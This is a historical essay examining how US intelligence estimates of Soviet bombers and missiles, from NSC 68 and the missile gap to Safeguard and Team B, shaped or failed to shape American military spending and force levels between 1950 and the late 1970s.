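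According to *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which opposed Safeguard, 1,260 warheads were not enough to justify starting work immediately. Wohlstetter's calculation relied on reprogramming, in which an attacker notices which missiles have failed and sends others to the same targets. Without it, the attacker has to decide in advance which silos will receive a second warhead, and wastes many of the spares.

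Suppose that one warhead in five fails, and the attacker aims one at each of 1,000 silos and keeps 260 in reserve. With reprogramming, about 208 of the spares will work, enough to replace the 200 failures, so every silo receives one working warhead. Without reprogramming, 260 silos have two warheads aimed at them and 740 have only one. The outcome also depends on the chance that a working warhead destroys its silo, which is determined by the warhead's accuracy and explosive power and by the silo's hardness, the amount of blast it can withstand. Wohlstetter assumed a 95 percent chance, and the table compares that with 75 percent.

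| Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Missiles surviving with reprogramming | Missiles surviving without it |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5 percent | 19 percent |
| 75 percent | 25 percent | 34 percent |

The failure rate and the 75 percent are illustrative, and neither man did this exact calculation. Wohlstetter apparently assumed that the attacker could not replace 15 percent of the failures. But in the table, either change alone accounts for most or all of the gap between 5 and 25 percent. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who also testified against Safeguard, told senators that the calculations differed only in their assumptions about accuracy, hardness and Soviet targeting. Rathjens later wrote that the mathematics was trivial and the disagreement came from judgments about what the Soviet Union would have six years later.

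Some of those judgments had more support than others. Wohlstetter told senators there were well-known methods for reprogramming missiles. Rathjens replied that he knew of no reason to believe either country used them. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the Pentagon for more than a decade, agreed in a letter in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972) that reprogramming was possible in principle, but noted that the United States had considered it for Minuteman and rejected it. A Soviet planner would need to calculate or select new flight paths within seconds. Garwin thought a planner who wanted to destroy the silos would instead build enough warheads to aim two at each.

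In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine his opponents' conduct. The society was a professional body for people who use mathematics to study military and business decisions. In 1971 its committee published a report that praised his work and criticized theirs. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, objected that the committee had examined whether Minuteman was in danger but ignored whether Safeguard could protect it. Leslie Edie, a vice president of the society, defended the narrow scope in the same set of letters as Garwin's, saying that a fuller inquiry would have been far beyond the committee's means.

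Doty, a biochemist, made a more damaging point about the number of SS-9s. Safeguard's proponents had used pessimistic values for Soviet tactics and accuracy, but their figure of 420 to 500 missiles made the best possible case for the system. With many fewer Soviet missiles, enough Minutemen would survive without any defense, and with many more, the attack would overwhelm the interceptors. A true worst-case planner would have had to consider 800 or 1,000 missiles, and would have found Safeguard useless. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, conceded a year after the announcement that the Soviet threat could turn out larger than Safeguard was designed to handle.

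The committee also put the burden of proof on the doubters, a rule that keeps a threat in the estimate until someone proves it impossible. One way to attack both bombers and missiles was a "pin-down," in which submarines would explode warheads over the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles in their silos while other warheads destroyed the bomber bases. The committee wrote that anyone who disputed this had to consider all reasonable tactics and show that none would work. Garwin answered that nobody had proposed even one reasonable tactic.

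Rathjens made mistakes too. He accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the attacker could replace every failed missile, and later admitted he was wrong. Howard Margolis, a defense analyst who had written a long account of the debate, thought the committee was biased but still found that Rathjens had exaggerated how well Minuteman would do under very conservative assumptions. Rathjens backed away from that impression two months before the Senate narrowly let Safeguard go ahead in August 1969. He had also told senators that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s whatever happened.

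The Soviet Union did not have the projected force on time. In late 1971 the Federation of American Scientists noted in its newsletter that Americans had still seen no confirmed Soviet test of independently aimed warheads, and Rathjens said he would now raise his survival estimate. By 1972 the Federation was urging the administration to tell the public that the threat to Minuteman was receding. The danger was further off than Wohlstetter's figure implied, but his opponents still thought it was real. In a later statement that Rathjens endorsed, the Federation accepted that the Soviet Union might plausibly threaten many of the silos within a decade.

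The 5 percent figure was defensible for planning, if a president wanted to know how bad things could get. It was a poor forecast, because it would have come true only if the Soviet Union had built missiles at the projected rate, equipped them all with accurate multiple warheads and mastered reprogramming within about six years. Even then, the United States would have had its submarines. Rathjens calculated in his 1969 talk that 400 of the roughly 4,000 American warheads would destroy three-quarters of Soviet industry.

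### Missing data

Analysts had to argue over assumptions because they had no experience of nuclear war to draw data from. Doty points out that operations research began in the Second World War, when its practitioners could study where bombs had fallen and use the results to predict the next raid. After 1945 many of them applied the same methods to nuclear strategy, using assumptions in place of battle data. Computers then produced precise answers from very uncertain inputs, which Garwin compared to a brilliant operation on a misdiagnosed patient.

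*'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'* (Kaufman, Paine and colleagues, 2012) argues that after the Second World War the American government spent enormous sums on predicting the future, through intelligence estimates, scenarios, simulations and technology forecasts, and very little by comparison on its own history and archives. Leaders have always consulted oracles, it argues, but now whole bureaucracies existed to provide foresight. As the retort in the title rightly suggests, a general and a civilian analyst both had only scenarios to draw on when they argued about nuclear war, even though the general could claim experience of conventional war.

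The Soviet government also deliberately supplied misleading information. After Sputnik, Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power, as Thielmann recounts for the Arms Control Association. Analysts without photographs had little evidence against the boast, and believing it was the cautious choice.

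### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging means assuming that an adversary will do what you would do in its place. It is an easy way to fill gaps in the evidence, since analysts know how their own side thinks. Garthoff traces the bomber overestimate partly to mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet military would "require." American strategy relied on long-range bombers, and American analysts expected Moscow to want a similar fleet. They had less reason to consider that Soviet generals might worry mostly about Europe and want medium bombers. Rathjens gave a cruder example, saying that the United States had built one Minuteman missile a day because it feared that the Soviet Union might do the same.

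Mirror-imaging can also make estimates too low. Analysts who expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 launchers aimed at Europe and Asia were applying their own idea of how many were enough.

American analysts also expected the Soviet Union to copy American weapons, but they usually did not assume it shared American motives. Garthoff writes that until the late 1950s, analysts could not plainly acknowledge in the estimates that Soviet leaders built forces partly to defend themselves and deter an attack. Most Americans considered their own bombers defensive, but the analysts saw Soviet bombers as evidence of a plan to attack.

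### The interests of the services

The Air Force gave the highest missile forecasts and had the most to gain from them, since it would operate most of the American missiles built in response. Thielmann thinks it is hard to reach firm conclusions about motive, and an officer who spends a career studying bombers may honestly come to think that bombers matter most. But people with a stake in an estimate can influence it without lying, by choosing which end of the range to quote. According to a historian Thielmann cites, Kennedy had received lower figures from the Eisenhower administration but preferred the Air Force's.

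The Army had a similar stake in missile defense. In 1959 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, gave it responsibility for stopping enemy missiles, which Doty notes was the Army's only role in the new field of space. Its officers kept developing such systems for a decade, though the government's own technical advisers increasingly opposed them. In January 1967 President Johnson asked his past and present science advisers and the Pentagon's research chiefs whether a national defense against Soviet missiles would work, and all said no. Safeguard, which was meant to protect missile silos, reused components of the earlier city defense, including large, fragile radars that were poorly suited to the job. Garwin believed that the Defense Department would have recognized this years earlier if it had not been committed to selling the existing technology.

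The same problem extends beyond the military services. Thielmann observes that the government often hires companies for technical assessments of foreign weapons, and some of those companies could win the contracts to counter them. The Cato Institute chapter suggests that investigators may overlook such motives because blaming a bad estimate on self-interest makes enemies, while blaming it on faulty perception leads to recommendations for better intelligence and analysis, which threaten nobody's budget. The point is fair, although Cato has its own reason to prefer explanations based on self-interest.

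### Possible and probable

Estimators could also mislead by leaving out how likely a danger was. Between 1946 and 1952 the agencies wrote one series of estimates on whether Soviet leaders intended to start a war and another on what they could do in one. The second series described worst cases, usually a year and a half to two years ahead, and as the date approached the agencies postponed it. In an August 1950 memorandum, the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs that it could use against the United States, although the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons. That December the agencies wrote that they could not disregard the possibility that Moscow had already decided on general war, a claim that no evidence available to them could have disproved.

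By the late 1950s the same habit had distorted the comparison at the center of the missile gap. Thielmann explains that politicians compared the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build. The American figure came from budgets and contracts and was fairly certain, while the Soviet figure was an upper limit. A country that compares its own plans with the most its rival could build will nearly always appear to be falling behind.

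Defense Secretary Gates's switch to probable figures in January 1960 made the comparison fairer. The CIA forecast 36 missiles for that year, assuming an "orderly" rate of production, while the Air Force had once expected 500. But probable figures still depended on the available evidence, and the actual number was two. The change did not settle the argument either, and in October Kennedy was still saying that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

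The habit of emphasizing the worst case came back after the Cold War. In 1998 a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that several countries could have ICBMs within five years. The 1999 National Intelligence Estimate on missile threats gave both "could" and "most likely" projections, but it began with what could happen, including an Iranian ICBM test in the second half of the 2000s.

### What the underestimates taught

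The estimators' strongest defense is that they had also underestimated the threat at times, and had learned to be careful. Besides undercounting troops, bombers and missiles, they had underestimated the growth of Soviet military spending and the supply of uranium for bombs in the mid-1950s. An officer who remembered those failures had good reason to distrust a reassuring forecast, and a superior was more likely to forgive him for predicting a missile that never appeared than for failing to predict one that did.

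This defense works better for the 1970s than for the missile gap. Analysts who had been surprised by the rapid missile-building of the late 1960s kept expecting that pace for years. The underestimates of the early 1950s probably mattered less, because they caused no public dispute and, in Garthoff's judgment, had no important influence on policy. He describes the jump in missile forecasts after Sputnik as somewhat panicked.

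The low ICBM forecasts began soon after the missile gap was found not to exist, perhaps because analysts who had just been embarrassed by a high number were reluctant to publish another. This is a guess based on the timing, since the evidence that analysts overcorrected is much better for the 1970s.

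## Did inflated estimates cause the US build-up of 1950 to 1963?

Officials can cite a wrong estimate without changing what the government buys. Between 1950 and 1963, American officials and politicians raised four alarms about Soviet power: the policy paper NSC 68, the supposed bomber gap, the secret Gaither report, and the supposed missile gap. Military budgets were several times larger in 1963 than in 1950. But the biggest increase came during the Korean War, and President Eisenhower largely refused to fund a response to one of the four alarms.

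### NSC 68 and the Korean War

Before 1950 President Truman kept the armed forces on a small budget. For fiscal 1950, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for about $18 billion and got $13.3 billion, according to Time's *Why Was the U.S. Unarmed?* In January 1950 Truman still thought $19 billion would cover the country's security costs in the next fiscal year.

In April 1950 a State Department team under Paul Nitze finished NSC 68. NSC 68 said that Soviet ideology could become "fatally dangerous" to the American way of life. The program it proposed would have raised the defense budget from about $13 billion a year to as much as $50 billion. These figures come from the Vandenberg Coalition (2026), an advocacy group that admires the document.

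NSC 68 cited the CIA only once, for the forecast of 200 Soviet atomic bombs by mid-1954, and treated that date as the time of greatest danger. Garthoff considers the forecast somewhat too high, but the other agencies had agreed to it, so it looks like an honest error. NSC 68 is easier to fault for leaving out the CIA's calmer view of Soviet intentions. Other agencies had rejected that view, but readers had no way of knowing that the experts disagreed.

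When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, Truman had not approved NSC 68 and nobody had begun to carry it out (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, 2000). In a letter to Congress on 1 August, he requested another $4 billion in military aid for other countries, giving the attack on Korea as the reason (Truman Library, 1950). Late that year China sent a huge army into the war, and on 9 December Truman wrote in his diary that World War III seemed to have arrived. Officials spent early 1951 preparing budgets to carry out NSC 68/4, a later version of the paper (Wilson Center, *Korea and the Fear of World War III*). They also brought forward the date for finishing the expansion, originally mid-1954.

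On 30 April 1951 Truman asked Congress for $60.7 billion for fiscal 1952, compared with $47.6 billion for the year then ending. Spending lagged behind these sums because contractors need time to deliver weapons. Truman expected to spend $19.4 billion in fiscal 1951 and $39.5 billion in fiscal 1952. Time's *The Cost of Security* put the two-year bill for American security, including aid to allies, at $140 billion.

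The Korean War explains the timing of this increase and probably most of its size, but much of the money was not for Korea. The 1951 budgets paid for a huge expansion of American forces and of military aid to Europe, while the government looked for an acceptable cease-fire in Korea. Eisenhower's request for fiscal 1957, which began three years after the armistice, was still $34.9 billion, more than two and a half times the fiscal 1950 budget. NSC 68 had given officials a plan for a lasting build-up, which they could use once the war made Congress willing to fund it. Without the war, Truman might have accepted some increase, but nothing in his earlier budgets suggests he would have tripled them.

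The forecast of Soviet atomic bombs probably contributed much less to the build-up than the Korean War did. In November 1950, five months into the war, US intelligence agencies raised their estimate of the Soviet stockpile in mid-1954 from 200 bombs to 245 and began warning of a grave danger of general war. The war seems to have influenced these estimates more than they influenced the budget.

### What the bomber hearings bought

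The Symington subcommittee heard 100 witnesses on American air power in 63 sessions, and its published record ran to a million words. Three of its five members were Democrats. The two Republicans, Leverett Saltonstall and James Duff, rejected the majority's conclusions in a dissent that Air & Space Forces Magazine printed in April 1957 as *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report*. Congress had voted the extra money long before then, and the CIA had already begun to lower its bomber figures.

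The extra money the Senate voted for the Air Force was less than 3 percent of Eisenhower's defense budget. Republicans had offered $500 million and Democrats $1.16 billion, so the parties were about $660 million apart.

The hearings probably did affect the vote, however. The Press reported that the House was cutting a quarter from Eisenhower's foreign aid request that June, so Congress was not simply in a mood to spend. It cut one part of the president's security program while adding to the part senators had been hearing about for two months.

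But after Congress appropriates money, the executive branch still decides whether to spend it. After the vote, the Democrats had to demand that the administration use the money for B-52s. Defense Secretary Wilson had raised the production goal before LeMay made his request, and the next year he cut it below its original level. Even so, the Air Force had about 630 B-52s by 1962, roughly four times the number of Soviet heavy bombers. The hearings probably weren't responsible for most of them, because the production program was under way before the hearings opened.

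### The Gaither report

Fred Kaplan, a journalist who wrote a history of American nuclear strategists, thinks alarm about missiles replaced alarm about bombers almost directly. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel discussion, he recalled that when CIA analysts showed the Soviet Union could not be building 500 bombers, the estimators decided the Soviets must be building 500 missiles.

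In 1957 Eisenhower asked a panel under H. Rowan Gaither for advice on early warning and on protecting civilians from a nuclear attack. The members widened the question to cover most of American nuclear strategy, and Nitze wrote much of their report. They delivered it on 7 November, a month after Sputnik. They recommended stronger offensive and defensive forces, faster missile programs, a reorganized Defense Department and continued talks with Moscow on limiting arms. The full program would have cost about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters.

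The panel relied on very high projections of Soviet missile numbers. Those projections were wrong, but the official estimate that the agencies issued a month later also allowed for 500 missiles by mid-1961. Judged by the evidence available in late 1957, the panel's report was no more inflated than the government's own estimates.

Eisenhower kept the report secret, but its conclusions soon leaked. One newspaper ran the story under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". Readers learned that a presidential panel was frightened, but they could not read its evidence or compare it with the photographs from the U-2 spy plane, whose existence Eisenhower would not reveal.

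Eisenhower rejected most of the spending the Gaither report proposed. National defense spending rose from about $45 billion in fiscal 1957 to about $48 billion in fiscal 1960, little more than inflation, while the full Gaither program would have added nearly $9 billion a year. Of the report's proposals, the shelters fared worst. President Kennedy's administration later approved substantial spending on civil defense, but Congress never agreed to it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a State Department account of Kennedy's defense policy.

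Missile programs fared better. By January 1961 Eisenhower's government was planning for 540 Minuteman ICBMs by mid-1964 and had authorized 19 submarines to carry Polaris, the Navy's nuclear missile. The Gaither panel may have prompted some of this, but Sputnik and the Soviet missile tests also created pressure for more missiles, and Thielmann thinks some adjustment was overdue anyway. Eisenhower was unusually well placed to resist the panel's other proposals because he was a famous general in his second term and had seen intelligence that his critics had not.

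### The missile gap as a campaign issue

Missile supporters in the Air Force used claims of a Soviet lead before anyone spoke of a missile gap. In the early 1950s, most Air Force leaders preferred bombers and were skeptical of missiles. Colonel Edward Hall, who was designing the first American ICBM, reportedly admitted faking an intelligence report on Soviet rocket engines so that nobody would shut down his work. In 1953 Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official, filled a scientific committee with ICBM supporters, who wrote early the next year that the Soviets were "significantly ahead of us in the strategic missile field." The claim helped win over Congress, and in September 1955 Eisenhower gave the ICBM the highest national priority. These accounts come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Siloed Thinking*, a critique of current plans to replace the Minuteman.

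If the story about Hall is true, it is the clearest case of deliberate threat inflation in the period. It is also an awkward example for critics of threat inflation, because the Soviet Union did successfully test an ICBM before the United States, so there was a good case for hurrying.

After 1957 most of official Washington believed in some version of the missile gap. Kaplan says that nearly everyone in American intelligence thought Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. That would have taken more than 40 or 50 missiles, so CIA analysts who found little evidence of deployment were reluctant to believe the Soviet Union had so few. They would have had to reconsider Soviet aims as well as the size of the Soviet force. The Air Force, whose budget gained from a large Soviet force, readily believed in one.

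Kennedy used the issue in his 1958 Senate campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. He blamed the Eisenhower administration's "complacent miscalculations" and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks". Senator Symington, who also wanted the Democratic nomination, went further and accused the administration of manipulating intelligence to mislead the public. Eisenhower tried to calm the argument in July 1960 by having the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Air Command and CIA director Allen Dulles brief Kennedy.

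Historians still argue about what Kennedy learned from these briefings. He could not have heard that the gap was false, because the agencies did not know this and were still forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles. But the CIA's near-term figures had been falling since 1957, and he still spoke as if a Soviet lead were certain. Thielmann considers Kennedy's numbers a minor fault, since they came from agency estimates that later had to be lowered. He thinks Kennedy was more misleading when he implied that a new administration could remove the underlying danger.

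Kennedy also argued, more convincingly, that nobody could be certain either way and that he would rather "err on the side of security." This insurance argument was a reasonable basis for spending more in 1960, but it does not support the flat prediction he made that October of a Soviet lead. Tim Naftali, a historian on the same panel as Kaplan, points out that Kennedy would have been hard to answer. Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin and behaving as if he had the stronger force, and Eisenhower could not easily tell voters that it was a bluff.

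In early February 1961, Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, told reporters at a background briefing that the missile gap was unlikely to appear. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* called the episode the administration's first embarrassment. The evidence was still incomplete, and the government lacked figures firm enough to settle the question until new estimates circulated in June and especially in September, after satellites had photographed more of the Soviet Union. On a secret White House recording, McNamara later blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon." Kennedy joked that he had been one of the patriotic and misguided men who spread it.

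On 20 February 1961, about two weeks after his briefing and before the estimates of Soviet missiles were settled, McNamara recommended an extra $2 billion for nuclear and conventional forces. He brought forward five Polaris submarines by ten months and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The Office of the Historian says he chose to build Polaris faster because an enemy could not easily find the submarines, which would have been a good reason with or without a missile gap. The new administration also had advice from a team led by Nitze, who had urged larger forces on three presidents in a row. His team wanted some ability to "win" a nuclear war in addition to a secure deterrent, a goal that did not depend on how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

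### Why a thousand Minutemen?

Plans for the American missile force did not shrink in 1961, as they should have if estimates of Soviet missiles had determined its size. In his September *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara wrote that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 working ICBM launchers, and a new National Intelligence Estimate that month put the number at no more than 25. Yet he recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles by mid-1967, with 900 in fixed silos and 100 on railway cars. He also wanted 656 Polaris missiles, enough for 41 submarines, while Eisenhower had authorized only 19 submarines.

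The increase in Minutemen was smaller than it looks. McNamara planned to have 600 in place by mid-1964, only 60 more than Eisenhower had wanted by that date. The rest would come in later years, which Eisenhower's goal did not cover.

The Air Force wanted 2,300 fixed missiles and 300 mobile ones. Altogether, the services' proposals would have cost about $10 billion more than McNamara's over five years. The table gives the number of additional missiles that he and the service chiefs wanted to buy in the 1963 budget.

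| Recommended by | Fixed Minuteman | Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara | 100 | 96 |
| Army chief | 100 | 96 |
| Navy and Marine chiefs | 100 | 160 |
| Air Force chief | 600 | 0 |
| Joint Chiefs collectively | 300 | 128 |

All the chiefs had access to the same intelligence. The Navy wanted the most submarine missiles and the Air Force wanted none. The Army, which would operate neither weapon, agreed with McNamara. LeMay, by then the Air Force chief of staff, protested in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* that McNamara's lower numbers were not justified.

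McNamara did not rely on a missile gap. He told Kennedy that even if the Air Force's pessimistic estimate was right, the two countries would be equal in mid-1964, with about 850 ICBMs each, and the United States would be well ahead in everything else. He was confident of finding out in time if the Soviet Union built more than anyone expected. He was expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, and a new missile in a hardened silo would take about 26 months from order to deployment. This was cheaper insurance than building extra missiles in advance, because the government could build them only if it needed them.

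Other parts of the memorandum still relied on worst-case assumptions. McNamara listed the Soviet targets that the United States might need to destroy in 1967, and between 400 and 1,100 of them were hardened missile silos, about half of all the targets at the high end. There was no evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening its missiles, but he included the silos because hardening would be "such a logical choice" for Soviet planners.

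But even these silos cannot explain the number of Minutemen. McNamara calculated that, under middling assumptions, his force would destroy only 7 percent of the silos in a retaliatory attack, and the services' much larger force only 25 percent. He told Kennedy that the larger force would add very little. This was true for cities, where the results were identical, but less true for unprotected missile sites. In the pessimistic case, his force would destroy 2 percent of the sites within range of Europe, and the services' force 96 percent. The Air Force had a stronger military argument than he admitted, although it depended on the Soviet Union leaving those missiles unprotected.

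Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* examines intelligence, strategy, alternative weapons and the pressures on Kennedy as separate explanations for the build-up, and concludes that the numbers resulted mainly from political bargaining. The government's own papers support him. The *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961) reported the views of the president's senior advisers, including the secretary of state, the national security adviser and the science adviser. Most of them thought McNamara's forces exceeded anything "that can be justified on purely military grounds", particularly in light of the newer intelligence. They also foresaw trouble with the public, because Americans had come to believe that security required ever more missiles, and the president would now have to tell them for the first time that the country was approaching the number it needed.

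Carl Kaysen, a deputy to the national security adviser, and the budget bureau both argued unsuccessfully for cuts in the missile program. The Minuteman plan grew after the missile gap had disappeared, reaching 1,300 missiles by 1963 before McNamara reduced it to 1,200.

McNamara's reasons changed between 1961 and 1963. In 1961 he rejected "minimum deterrence", a force designed only to destroy Soviet cities, because he also wanted to strike Soviet military targets. By November 1963 his main test was whether the United States could absorb an attack and still kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. In the *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, budget director Kermit Gordon used McNamara's own calculations to show how little the last few hundred Minuteman missiles would add. The figures in the table are for mid-1969 and include the effect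 of bombers and submarines.

| Minutemen | Soviet deaths, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Soviet deaths, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

In the expected case, the United States could have passed McNamara's test with no Minutemen. In the pessimistic case it needed almost exactly 1,000, but the test cannot be the source of that number, because McNamara had recommended 1,000 two years before he adopted the test. In 1961 he had also described the combination of all his pessimistic assumptions as "very unfavorable and relatively improbable".

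Gordon proposed deferring 50 missiles and slowing the rest, without asking Johnson to abandon the 1,200. This would have taken $571 million out of the funds requested for 1965. Even so, he expected three objections, only the first of which concerned the Soviet Union. Estimates of Soviet strength were uncertain, the Joint Chiefs other than the Air Force had already accepted less than the Air Force wanted, and Congress and the public might not accept a military budget that, for the first time, included no further strategic build-up. The government eventually stopped at 1,000 missiles.

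The two services also had strategies that suited their weapons. Polaris was too inaccurate to hit much besides cities, so the Navy argued that a small, hidden force aimed at cities was enough to deter an attack. If the Navy was right, the Air Force's missiles were largely unnecessary. The Air Force preferred to attack Soviet nuclear forces, which required many more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists considers this rivalry a main cause of the American arsenal's size. The Federation has reason to emphasize the rivalry because it opposes the current replacement program, but the chiefs' requests in 1961 fit its account well.

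The Soviet Union had passed McNamara's figure of a thousand by 1970, so a defender could reply that it did not look excessive for long. But the agencies were not forecasting this when he chose the number, and he had built extra production capacity in case of a surprise.

The 1961 and 1963 papers suggest that the high estimates had their main effect before anyone corrected them. By then, the estimates had helped start programs and led voters to expect growth, and senators had campaigned on them. When the estimates fell, officials found new arguments for roughly the same force. An accurate estimate in 1957 might have changed more than the accurate one did in 1961, because the Air Force did not yet have Minuteman contracts to protect and Kennedy had not yet campaigned on the missile gap.

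## Did threat estimates drive US military spending from 1969 to 1989?

Adjusted for inflation, US military purchases fell every year from 1969 to 1976, then rose for about a decade. Officials warned about Soviet missiles throughout both periods, so the warnings alone cannot explain the budget. They may still have determined which weapons the government bought, or helped reverse the decline in the late 1970s.

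### Safeguard and the SS-9

The missile defense that Nixon announced in March 1969 predated the main argument for it. In 1967 the Johnson administration had decided to build a light system called Sentinel, which McNamara justified as a defense against China because he did not want to speed up the arms race with Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's officials renamed the system Safeguard and kept essentially the same missions, including some protection for Minuteman silos. The deputy defense secretary, Packard (1970), recalled in *PackardSafeguardMemo JAN 1970* that the design was first called "modified Sentinel".

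In public, the administration now based its case mainly on the Soviet SS-9 missile. In May 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American ICBMs would survive a Soviet attack in 1975. The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969) reported that he assumed 500 SS-9s with three warheads each. The Soviet Union had just over 200, and Foster's figure was based on intelligence about the maximum number it could build.

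Officials had other reasons for the plan in private, and the concerns they raised did not depend on the SS-9. Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's published record, includes a discussion among Nixon's senior advisers that March. Vice President Spiro Agnew asked what good the system would do if the Soviets could still damage American cities. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the administration was not stressing the Chinese threat enough, since a few Chinese missiles might deter the United States from helping to defend Taiwan. Nixon asked how long the country would keep a credible first-strike capability against China.

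The SS-9 could threaten the silos on the scale Foster described only if each of its three warheads could hit a separate target. A National Intelligence Estimate concluded that the version under test could not do this, which contradicted a recent public statement by Defense Secretary Laird. In June 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked CIA director Richard Helms to "clarify" the passage, a request Garthoff describes as unprecedented interference. Helms had the passage reviewed, and the drafters changed the wording but kept the finding.

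A few months later Laird objected, through an aide, to a judgment in the next draft that Soviet leaders would not find it feasible to acquire the ability to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Helms removed it, and the State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a dissent. The deletion probably mattered more than the earlier change, because the deleted judgment explained why even a large SS-9 force might not be very dangerous. Within about a year all the agencies agreed that the SS-9 did not carry MIRVs. The first Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs entered service in 1975.

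Laird had some new evidence. In April, his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* (1969) had pointed to recent SS-9 tests. But a CIA memorandum on the public debate accepted that the warning of a Soviet first-strike capability by the mid-1970s was not based on a new or greatly revised estimate. In June, the New York Times reporter Peter Grose wrote in *Soviet Nuclear Intentions* that the agencies had reportedly agreed the Soviet Union was not then seeking such a capability, although it probably wanted more than parity.

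Senators were unusually skeptical of Safeguard, which the Armed Services Committee approved by only 10 votes to 7. According to the University of Toronto's *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*, Canada's ambassador told his government that the dissenting senators would file a report opposing a major defense system, the first that most commentators could remember. The main opposition proposal, described in Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*, would have allowed research but forbidden deployment.

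On 6 August 1969 the Senate voted on three amendments to restrict Safeguard. Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican who wanted no money spent on the system, first proposed banning research as well as deployment and lost 89 to 11. Other opponents then persuaded her to offer a version that stopped all work on Safeguard but permitted research on other systems, Time recounts. It failed on a 50–50 tie, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress*, a record of congressional roll calls. The other amendment, which would have barred only deployment, lost 51 to 49, Voteview shows. The last two votes were so close that the SS-9 argument could easily have decided them.

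Presidential lobbying could also affect spending. In August 1970 opponents in the Senate tried to remove $322.2 million for additional Safeguard sites and lost 52 to 47 (Voteview). According to a White House diary from the Nixon Library (1970), Nixon telephoned senators to thank them and to secure wavering senators' support for the next vote.

By then the Defense Department knew that the SS-9 argument could also be used against Safeguard. According to *HAK FY71 Safeguard Decision JAN 1970* (1970), a paper on the following year's program, the department acknowledged that the Soviets could "simply overwhelm" the system with more missiles, and in response proposed a $750 million program to develop better components. Only one site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, ever became fully operational. It did so in September 1975, and Congress voted to close it almost immediately.

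### Team B

By the mid-1970s many critics thought the estimates were too low, citing the low missile forecasts that Wohlstetter had publicized. Several members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the White House, thought the newer estimates also understated the threat. They proposed giving a second group the same secret data and asking it for a rival estimate. William Colby refused while he was CIA director, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

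Sixteen outside experts worked in three panels. Two studied technical questions, Soviet missile accuracy and air defense. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet strategic objectives and became known as Team B. Its advisers included Nitze, who had led the work on NSC 68 and written much of the Gaither report, and Paul Wolfowitz, a younger official. Some members of the advisory board were meanwhile organizing the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against arms control talks and détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow.

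The official drafters began mostly with weapons that satellites could photograph and radar could track. They projected these forces forward and negotiated the text with the other agencies. Team B began with Soviet aims, which it inferred largely from Soviet military writings and the scale of the build-up, and interpreted the weapons in that light. It accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear strategy as Americans did. The organizers had chosen people who were already skeptical of Moscow, so nobody on the panel argued the other side.

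This method made some of Team B's conclusions hard to disprove. For example, American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing ways to detect submarines without sound. Team B treated this lack of evidence as ominous. Evidence of such a program would also have been ominous, so nothing the agencies found could have lowered Team B's estimate of the threat.

Team B's main claim was that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It wrote that within ten years they might well expect "a degree of military superiority" that would let them challenge vital Western interests directly. It also made more specific claims, which Garthoff compared with what happened.

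| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire medium bomber | About 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile ICBM | The agencies were wrong to expect a small program | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| SS-20 intermediate-range missile | The Soviet Union might convert it into an ICBM | It converted none |
| Mobile missile defense | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
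| Military spending | The civilian economy would not restrain it | Growth had just slowed and stayed slow for years |

Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. He was not a neutral judge, because he had worked on the arms negotiations that the panel's sponsors opposed, but the bomber count does not depend on his opinions. Some of the errors were ordinary forecasting mistakes, while others went beyond the evidence available in 1976. For example, Team B asserted that parity played no noticeable role in Soviet military thinking, which Garthoff calls demonstrably untrue.

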